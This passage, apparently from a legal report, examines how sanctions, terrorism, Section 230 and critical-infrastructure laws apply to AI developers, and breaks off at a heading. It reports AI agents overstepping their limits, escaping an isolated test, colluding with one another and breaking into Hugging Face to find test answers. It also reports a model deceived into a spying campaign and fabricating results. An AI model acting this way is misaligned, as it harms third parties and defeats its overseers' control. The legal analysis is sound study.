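As of early December 2026, OFAC does not appear to have announced a penalty against any AI developer for serving a blocked person or an embargoed territory. The agency publishes few cases of any kind. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counts 14 enforcement actions in 2025 and five early in 2026. In the closest case against a large software company, Microsoft agreed in 2023 to pay OFAC about $2.98 million over 1,339 apparent violations involving software and services that reached blocked persons and embargoed places, often through resellers.

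The lack of a case against an AI developer is weak evidence that developers have complied or that OFAC approves of their checks. Exodus settled nearly seven years after the last support reply at issue. OFAC now has ten years to bring a civil case, so it has until November 2032 to bring one over even the earliest ChatGPT conversations, from November 2022.

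## Anti-terrorism law and help given by a model

The US government designates many terrorist groups as foreign terrorist organisations and also puts them on OFAC's sanctions list. A developer that unknowingly serves such a group can therefore owe a civil penalty under sanctions law. The terrorism offences carry long prison sentences, but prosecutors must prove what the accused knew or intended, which usually matters more for a developer than what the model wrote.

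### Three federal offences

The two material-support statutes are "at the heart" of the Justice Department's terrorism prosecutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*. A third statute, section 842(p), covers instructions for making or using weapons.

| Statute | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Giving material support for certain violent crimes | Knowing or intending that someone will use the support to prepare or commit one of them | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
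| 18 U.S.C. 2339B | Giving material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knowing that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing such information | Intending its use in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends such a use | 20 years |

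Section 2339A can cover help given to a lone attacker, since it requires no link to an organisation. Section 2339B covers help given to an organisation, and the giver must know about the organisation but need not know of any planned attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that section 842(p) requires only one of its two mental elements. Posting bomb instructions for anyone to read is an offence only if the poster intends a violent crime to follow, but giving them to a particular person is an offence if the giver knows that person plans such a crime, even if the giver does not want it to happen. An abridged edition notes that courts have read "distribution" in other laws to include email, and that Congress was mainly thinking of the internet. Unlike export controls, section 842(p) has no exclusion for published information, so copying the instructions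 from a library book is no defence.

Model-level safeguards are more useful against terrorism than against sanctions violations, because a user who asks how to build a bomb and names a target has stated both the subject and the purpose of the request.

### Service, training and expert advice

Under the U.S. Code (2011), material support can be any property or service, including training and expert advice, except medicine and religious materials. The leading interpretation is the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group and others wanted to help the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and the Tamil Tigers, two designated organisations that also did political and humanitarian work. The planned help included teaching PKK members to resolve disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations.

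The plaintiffs argued that they did not want to further violence. The Court replied that section 2339B requires knowledge about the organisation, not an intention to help its attacks, and that Congress could constitutionally ban the plaintiffs' lessons in international law. The statute defines training as teaching a specific skill "as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as that which draws on "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The lessons met both definitions. The Court also held that a "service" means work done for an organisation or in coordination with it. Someone who independently writes an article praising the PKK therefore provides no service, but someone who writes the same article at its direction may.

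A hosted model's answers could count as a "service", "training" or "expert advice or assistance". Suppose the media office of a designated group has an account. Translating the group's statement is work done at its request and for its benefit, so it looks like a service. Teaching the office's staff to use video-editing software gives them a specific skill, so it could be training. Advice on petitioning the United Nations uses specialised knowledge, as it did in *Holder*, so it could be expert advice. A short explanation of what the United Nations does is probably general knowledge, but providing the account might still be a service.

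A company that runs software for a customer is serving that customer whether or not its staff are involved. This weakens any objection a developer could make that teaching and advising require a person who means to convey something, and that no employee sees the model's answer. The objection is weak for services and doubtful for training, since a flight school that replaced its instructors with an automated simulator would still be training pilots.

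The Supreme Court may soon clarify how much help counts as "material". In October 2026 it agreed to decide whether a Nigerian man's brief work as a cook for a terrorist group was material support that barred him from asylum (Law360, *Justices To Weigh If Cooking For Terrorists Bars Asylum*). The case is about immigration law, so the ruling will not directly define the crime of material support. But if the Court excludes trivial help, a developer whose model gave a designated group a few cooking recipes would have a better argument that this was not material support.

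The developer's best defence is usually that it did not know it was helping the group. If the media office signed up under a false name and asked only for translations, nobody at the company knew who the user was. If the user openly claimed to work for the group, whether the developer knew depends on who noticed the claim, as it does under the EAR's knowledge standard. A criminal court would probably require more than an unread alert as proof of knowledge.

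### Civil claims after *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Victims can also sue under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover three times their losses from an act of international terrorism. In 2016 the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA) extended this liability to anyone who aids and abets such an act by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". Aiding-and-abetting liability applies only if a designated organisation committed, planned or authorised the attack.

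The Supreme Court interpreted this wording in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS posts.

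The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong to help it succeed. ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and the algorithms matched its posts to interested users as they did any other content. The plaintiffs did not claim that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack, and they could not identify any general duty on communications companies to cut off customers they discover using a service for crime.

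The more plaintiffs can show of either knowledge or substantial help, the less they need to show of the other, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explained in a memo on the ruling. The Supreme Court left open that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, deliberately promoted one group's posts, or sold a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that an attack was foreseeable. Justice Jackson wrote in a concurrence that the decision was narrow and depended on the complaint before the Court.

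### Whether a model resembles a platform

A developer can make a good case that *Taamneh* protects it. It offers the same model to the public on the same terms, and it does not choose its customers' projects or read most of their conversations. The Court would not blame a telephone company for a drug deal arranged by phone, and a chatbot is also a general tool with many lawful uses. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is further evidence that the developer does not want an attack to succeed.

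But a model writes the answer itself, while a platform stores and ranks what other people write. If a user describes a building and asks for a plan to attack it, the model may produce new text that is useful mainly for that attack, then correct the plan as the user reports problems. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit that makes a similar claim about an ordinary crime, alleging that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman kill her husband. If a user planned a terrorist attack this way, the transcript would also supply the direct link to the attack that was missing in *Taamneh*. A lawyer for victims could add that a highly capable model with weak safeguards is one of the "dangerous wares" the Court had in mind.

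The comparison with a platform is therefore weak because the model writes the content itself, though it still holds fairly well for what the developer knows. Tailored instructions make the help more direct and substantial, but they are not evidence that anyone at the developer knew about the attack. The Court would accept less evidence of knowledge when the help is extraordinary, but it did not suggest that a claim could succeed without any. A claim over a single conversation that nobody reviewed would probably fail. A claim would be much stronger if staff had read the plan, recognised the group and let the model keep helping.

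### Later rulings on secondary liability

Courts have mostly followed *Taamneh*. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of terrorism claims against several international banks (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Wildman v. Deutsche Bank AG*). In March 2026 a trial court there ruled for Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Harkness and Linken (2026), in *Binance Win Shows Constraints On Anti-Terrorism Act Claims*, conclude that plaintiffs must describe a concrete link between the defendant and the attacks that injured them.

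The Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a copyright case, on 25 March 2026. Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to music piracy and cut off only 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Court held that Cox was not liable. A provider is liable only if it intends customers to use its service to infringe, not if it merely knows about the piracy and does too little to stop it. Plaintiffs can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

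Developers will certainly cite the decision. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, expects it to come up in disputes about "errant AI actors". A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so under the same test its developer might not be liable even after ignoring thousands of alerts. But the Court was limiting a form of liability that judges had created, whereas Congress expressly wrote aiding and abetting into JASTA. A developer's own model also produces the text, and the developer can to a large extent see and control it, while an internet provider cannot see or control most of what passes through its network.

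Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result in *Cox* but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She wrote that someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even if they don't want the shooting to happen. She also discussed *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico failed to hold gun makers liable for cartel violence partly because it did not identify specific criminal sales. Victims with a chat transcript could avoid that weakness by pointing to the exact answers the model gave.

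The main victory for plaintiffs is *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, decided in January 2026 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Victims of the Iraqi militia Jaysh al-Mahdi allege that drug and medical-equipment companies paid bribes, typically 20 percent of a contract's price, to a health ministry that the militia controlled. They also allege that the companies supplied free goods off the books, which the militia could sell to fund attacks. The court allowed the claims to proceed because these practices, if proved, were unlawful and far from "business as usual". The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and on 9 November 2026 the justices asked for the government's views, according to Law360's *Justices Seek US View On Pharma's Iraq Terror Liability*.

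Selling ordinary subscriptions is very different from paying the bribes alleged in *Atchley*. The comparison would be closer if a developer knew that a customer belonged to a terrorist group and still gave that customer special access, for example by switching off a safeguard.

### The dispute over Section 230

A claim that satisfies *Taamneh* could still face a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, the companion case to *Taamneh*, the lower court had held that Section 230 barred most of the claims over ISIS videos on YouTube. The Supreme Court declined to rule on that point because the complaint was likely to fail anyway.

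The immunity does not cover information that the service itself helped to create or develop, even in part, which is a serious problem for a developer whose model composed the answer. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated writing goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and would not be protected. His remarks are not binding, but they closely follow the statute's wording.

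Developers can argue that a model's knowledge comes from text other people wrote and that the user's prompt determines the subject. This argument is strongest when the model quotes a web page or corrects the spelling in a user's document. It is weak when the model writes a new attack plan, because no other person provided the plan. If a court accepted the argument for every answer, a model's developer would be better protected than a human consultant who had read the same sources.

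Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law, so it would not stop a prosecution for material support. Free speech is a separate defence. In litigation over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that OpenAI cannot rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Holder* gives little support to a free-speech defence for a developer that knowingly advises a designated group, because the Court upheld a ban on peaceful advice given by people.

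### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

Investigators have publicly linked commercial AI tools to two bombings in the United States. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before explosives in it went off. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Six days later the police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

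On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism. According to its criminal complaint against a second man, Daniel Park, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives. The complaint did not name the application.

The evidence shows that both men consulted a model, but not that either attack would have failed without one. The public accounts of the Las Vegas attack describe questions whose answers were also available elsewhere, and the Palm Springs complaint does not show how much the model's answers contributed to the bomb.

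The Palm Springs case also shows how section 2339A works. Prosecutors charged Park with material support for allegedly sending Bartkus large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. They had evidence that Park shared Bartkus's views and had discussed explosives with him. They did not charge the AI company, and no public evidence suggests that its staff knew of the plan. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the case never went to trial.

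Victims of either bombing would have struggled to sue under JASTA, however much a model had helped, because the act covers international terrorism and no designated organisation appears to have planned or authorised the attacks. The victims would have had to sue under ordinary state law on negligence or defective products. The lawsuits over the Florida shooting, in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped the gunman, are testing such claims. One is a federal case that a survivor brought in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

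### European rules written for public posts

The EU's main law on terrorist material online, Regulation 2021/784, has applied since 7 June 2022. A national authority can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU, and the service must comply within one hour of receiving the order. Terrorist content includes instructions for making explosives or other weapons for an attack. A company that systematically ignores orders can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

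The regulation covers material that a service stores at a user's request and makes available to the public. A private conversation with a model falls outside this description because the model wrote the dangerous part and only one person can read it. An authority is also unlikely to see the answer in time to issue an order, and deleting it an hour later would achieve little because the user may already have copied it. Platforms can recognise a known propaganda video when someone uploads it again, but a model may word the same instructions differently every time.

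A removal order makes more sense if the user publishes the conversation. Some chatbots let users create a public link to a chat, and a developer that stores the shared page is acting much more like an ordinary host. However, removing the page would not stop the model from giving the next user a similar answer. For private chats, the useful safeguards are the ones that work before the user sees the answer.

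### The UK's offences and Jonathan Hall's analysis

Several British terrorism offences apply to information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, possess or view online, without a reasonable excuse, a record likely to be useful to a terrorist. A user who obtains bomb instructions from a chatbot could commit this offence without planning an attack. Offences concerning encouragement and instruction are more relevant to the developer.

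Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers statements that encourage terrorism, but only if someone publishes them to members of the public. It is therefore hard to apply to a chatbot that privately urges one user to carry out an attack. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, talked to user-designed chatbots on the website Character.AI, including one that tried to recruit him to ISIS. He wrote in January 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it was hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what the chatbot had said.

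Hall returned to generative AI in his annual report on the Terrorism Acts in 2023, published in July 2025. He recommended that the government consider a new offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. This would close a gap in the law by covering people who deliberately build extremist chatbots. It would not cover the developer of a general-purpose model that a user manipulates into giving the same answers, since nobody designed the model to stir up hatred.

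His concern about responsibility is strongest for encouragement. Section 54 of the 2000 act, on weapons training, fits private chats better because it covers making instruction available to a single person as well as to the public. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the instructor knew of a terrorist purpose, but the accused has a defence if their involvement was wholly for some other purpose. That defence would normally protect a developer selling a general-purpose model, but it would be much less convincing for a company that advertised a model to extremists.

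The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search services to deal with illegal content, including terrorist material. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share material with one another. This left out chatbots that only answer their own users. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots.

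### Whether a developer must tell the police

Suppose a classifier flags a conversation in which a user describes a plan to bomb a railway station, and an analyst finds the plan credible. As of early December 2026, no general US federal law appears to require the developer to report the user. Online services must report child sexual abuse material, and banks must report funds belonging to designated terrorist organisations, but neither duty covers a violent plan in a chat. Failing to report a crime is ordinarily a federal offence only if the person also takes steps to conceal it. State incident-reporting laws for frontier developers mostly concern dangerous failures of models, not individual suspects.

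Federal privacy law lets communications services voluntarily give information to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its human reviewers could refer a case to the police when they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, showed how hard it is to set such a threshold. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. A ban keeps the developer from being further involved, but the user can still harm others.

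American courts may yet create a duty to warn. Since a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents*, many states have required therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, while a developer may have only an email address and a few paragraphs that could be fiction. That difference is a good reason not to impose a duty over every alert, but it is less persuasive once a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is real.

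EU law goes further. Under Article 14(5) of Regulation 2021/784, a hosting service that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the authorities. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if that information was not posted publicly. A chatbot that saves conversations for its users arguably hosts their prompts, so a developer that has seen the railway plan would be unwise to assume that Article 18 does not apply. Neither provision requires the developer to search every conversation for threats.

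The UK has the broadest duty to report. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence by failing, without reasonable excuse, to tell the authorities about information that they know or believe might materially help prevent an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is ten years. The duty applies to anyone, so it could cover an analyst in a developer's London office as well as the company. It is less clear how the duty would apply to an American company whose reviewers have never been in the UK.

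In all three systems, a developer's duties depend largely on what its staff have noticed, so these rules too can favour a company that never reviews its alerts. Legislators could reduce that advantage by requiring reports only when a trained reviewer finds a credible and imminent threat, and by protecting companies that report in good faith. If companies had to report every alert, the police would receive many reports about novelists, students and people in distress.

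## Critical-infrastructure law and attacks carried out with AI

Critical-infrastructure law mostly assumes there will be attackers and regulates the operators of the systems they target, whereas anti-terrorism law depends heavily on what a helper knew about an attacker.

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides it into 16 sectors, including energy, water, healthcare and information technology. EU and UK laws also use lists of sectors.

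Critical-infrastructure law places duties on operators for practical reasons. A water company knows its own network and can disconnect a pump, and a well-protected control system keeps out attackers regardless of who they are. The maker of a general-purpose tool, such as a laptop or a language model, cannot do any of this.

### What operators have to do

The US electricity rules are among the most detailed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. A federal regulator approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards apply to companies that run large power stations and the high-voltage grid, but exclude most local distribution. Each company must identify the computer systems that could disrupt the grid, restrict access to them, manage the risks from suppliers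 and practise its response to an attack.

Pipelines had no binding federal cybersecurity rules until 2021. In May of that year, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the US East Coast, for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then issued emergency directives to operators of the most important pipelines. The directives require operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and keep industrial controls separate from office networks. TSA must renew them about once a year, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules.

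A much broader reporting duty has yet to begin. Congress created it in 2022 through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but operators don't have to report anything under the act until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes a rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Operators would have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believed it had happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower rule.

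The EU has two directives, which member states turn into national law. NIS2 covers cybersecurity in 18 sectors and allows fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important organisations. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other dangers, such as sabotage and floods. The UK still relies on regulations from 2018 that cover energy, transport, health, water and some digital services. In November 2025, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them.

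| Law | First report of a serious incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | 1 hour | In force |
| TSA pipeline directives | 24 hours | Temporary and renewable; permanent rules proposed in November 2024 |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | Final rule under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | National laws due by October 2024; many countries were late |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | 24 hours | Countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify the entities it covers |
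| UK regulations of 2018 | 72 hours | The 2025 bill would shorten this to 24 hours |

The laws differ in when their reporting deadlines start and in how they define an incident. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies.

### How a developer is drawn in

These laws most often affect a developer as a supplier. If a power company uses a hosted model to read maintenance logs from its control systems, the CIP standards may require the company to plan for the risks its software suppliers create. The company might then require the developer, by contract, to disclose security flaws and report breaches. NIS2 also requires operators to consider their suppliers' security. In both cases the law binds the operator, and the developer's duty comes from the contract. The UK bill would go further and let regulators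 designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This would probably include a system that decides when to disconnect an overheating transformer, but it would not include one that only drafts a power company's documents. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

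A general-purpose model does not become high-risk just because someone could connect it to an electrical transformer. If a grid operator builds the disconnection system itself on a developer's API, the operator normally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The developer may have to help with information and documents, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. The critical-infrastructure category concerns AI that might fail while running infrastructure. It does not cover an attacker's chatbot, because nobody intends the chatbot to keep the grid safe.

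Developers also own or rent data centres, which governments increasingly regard as infrastructure in their own right. The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government support but no new legal duties. As introduced, the 2025 bill would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. A frontier developer's own British site could easily meet the higher threshold. NIS2 covers companies that provide data-centre services to others, but not sites used purely in-house.

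The United States does not treat data centres as a separate critical-infrastructure sector, but CIRCIA's proposed rule covers most larger organisations in the 16 existing sectors, which include information technology. A large AI developer would therefore probably have to report serious breaches of its own systems.

None of these laws requires a general-purpose model to refuse to help with an attack. If a criminal uses a hosted model to get into a water company's controls, the regulator can penalise the company for weak defences or for reporting the attack late, but it has no equivalent power over the model's developer. The EU's separate duties for general-purpose models come closer to such a requirement because they concern the risks a model creates for the public.

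A legal duty to refuse would also be hard to write. Operators hire specialists to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them, and those specialists ask a model many of the same questions a criminal would. The difference is the operator's permission, which a model cannot verify from the conversation.

### The 2024 framework and what followed

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. An advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write it. The framework recommended that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Unlike the binding laws, it called on developers to consider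 attacks on third parties.

It had little time to take effect, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the board and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. No later document divides responsibility in the same way. In December 2025 CISA and foreign partners published guidance for operators on using AI safely in industrial control systems. For developers, the nearest successor is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which provides for voluntary government previews of the most capable models and a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also calls for prosecutors to prioritize hacking carried out with AI.

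### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented attack with a commercial model predates that order. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude, through the company's coding agent, to spy on roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The attackers got into a small number of them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

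The attackers falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimates that the model then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The model also fabricated some results, so the operators had to check its work. Independent analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and that the operation was new in its volume and coordination.

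Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It says it spent ten days tracing the operation while banning accounts, notifying affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and working with the authorities.

The operators' reporting laws did not require those notifications. CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period will begin only when the victim reasonably believes an incident has happened, so an organisation that never notices a breach need never report it. The developer may notice first, because it can see activity against thirty targets while each target sees only the activity against itself, but these laws do not require it to tell them. Requiring developers to notify the apparent target of a serious attack, and protecting them from liability for good-faith mistakes, would fill this gap without relying on a model to judge anyone's purpose.

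Attacks of this kind are also becoming cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, so one attempt against each of thirty organisations would cost about £2,000. None of the models finished the attack, and the agency found their activity fairly easy to detect. The strongest American models did better in the July comparison with Kimi K3, but that comparison used a different simulation.

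### The same flaw, for repair or attack

A defender who asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software needs the same information as an attacker. If the model refuses both, the flaw remains and the attacker may find it by other means. If it answers both, the attacker may exploit the flaw before it is fixed, because hospitals can take months to install a patch.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Under this approach, the developer relies on what it knows about an organisation, so it does not need a classifier to distinguish repair from attack. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June when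 it let approved organisations, including infrastructure defenders, use Mythos 5 again.

Selecting who gets access creates problems. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges good reasons for tiered access but raises questions about who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded organisations have. It reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. Each developer sets its own terms, and organisations outside the United States are more likely to be left out.

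These criticisms matter for infrastructure because a frontier developer is unlikely to choose a small rural water company as a partner. The company benefits only if a software maker in the programme finds the flaw, writes a fix and gets the company to install it, and that last step is often the weakest. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-assisted campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Giving large companies a better model does little to fix these.

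Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating an intrusion and asked commercial models to analyse logs of the attacker's actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack material, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). The staff used open-source models instead. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity work only after the attack.

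### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It deliberately reduced their safeguards, because refusals would hide what they could do, and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some tasks may have had no known solution. The agents found a way online, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

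Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, put the intrusion at Hugging Face at roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, an average of at least one every ten seconds. An attack that fast could be over before a 72-hour reporting deadline. Reports can help other organisations prepare, but stopping the intrusion depends on the victim's own defences, and Hugging Face detected and stopped this one.

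OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack the next day. California's later complaint instead alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Cohen and colleagues describe a similar case that Anthropic disclosed days later. Its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that the company had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

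OpenAI called the July events a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling the models rogue because it shifts attention from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company. These accounts are compatible, but the difference in emphasis matters legally because computer-crime offences depend on what a person intended.

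### Whose intent counts

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would have committed a crime, but the question is more complex when an AI agent does it. OpenAI's staff apparently intended the agents to attack test software inside a closed environment. A company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

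According to OpenAI, one agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against its goal. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A third then told the second to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. If a human hacker had written these passages, they would be strong evidence of guilt. Here they show that the models could represent the limit on unauthorised action, but they don't show whether any employee intended to cross it.

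Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could use a recklessness clause, which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and an imperfect barrier to the internet looks reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must be intentional, which is the hardest element to prove against OpenAI.

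Their main precedent has the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused more harm than he expected. But he had written the program to enter other people's computers. They also cite a 2021 case in which a car maker's software update allegedly damaged a customer's vehicle, but the company had sent the update on purpose.

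A prosecutor would do better to concentrate on what employees knew. OpenAI says an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. After an outage on 4 July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing. If someone restarted the tests knowing that the agents were likely to enter other companies' computers, that would come much closer to intent. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how extensively the agents were communicating or understand what this meant. Failing to pass on a warning may be negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction under the act.

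Executive Order 14409 does not change this, because only Congress can change the elements of the offence. The order can make prosecutors more willing to bring a case. Cohen and colleagues go further, suggesting that it helps expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

A ruling on 4 August 2026 is more helpful for the ordinary case, in which a customer directs the agent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping assistant used customers' Amazon accounts on their instructions. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", and lifted an order against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant worked through the customer's computer and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's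 directly.

By that reasoning, the spies who directed Claude in 2025, not Anthropic, accessed the victims' computers. To convict a developer as their accomplice, prosecutors would generally have to prove that it meant to help the crime. The ruling is less helpful to OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because no customer was involved and OpenAI was running the agents itself. The decision was also preliminary, and the court left open whether a company might be responsible for an agent that was more autonomous or that communicated directly with another company's servers.

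The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic offence requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should also be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. A more serious offence covers reckless damage to things such as energy or water supplies, but the accused must know that the act is unauthorised. Another section, closer to a developer's ordinary business, forbids supplying a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. A company that sold a hacking model to customers it believed to be criminals could commit this offence. Screening customers and blocking misuse would give a company a strong defence.

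### California's lawsuit

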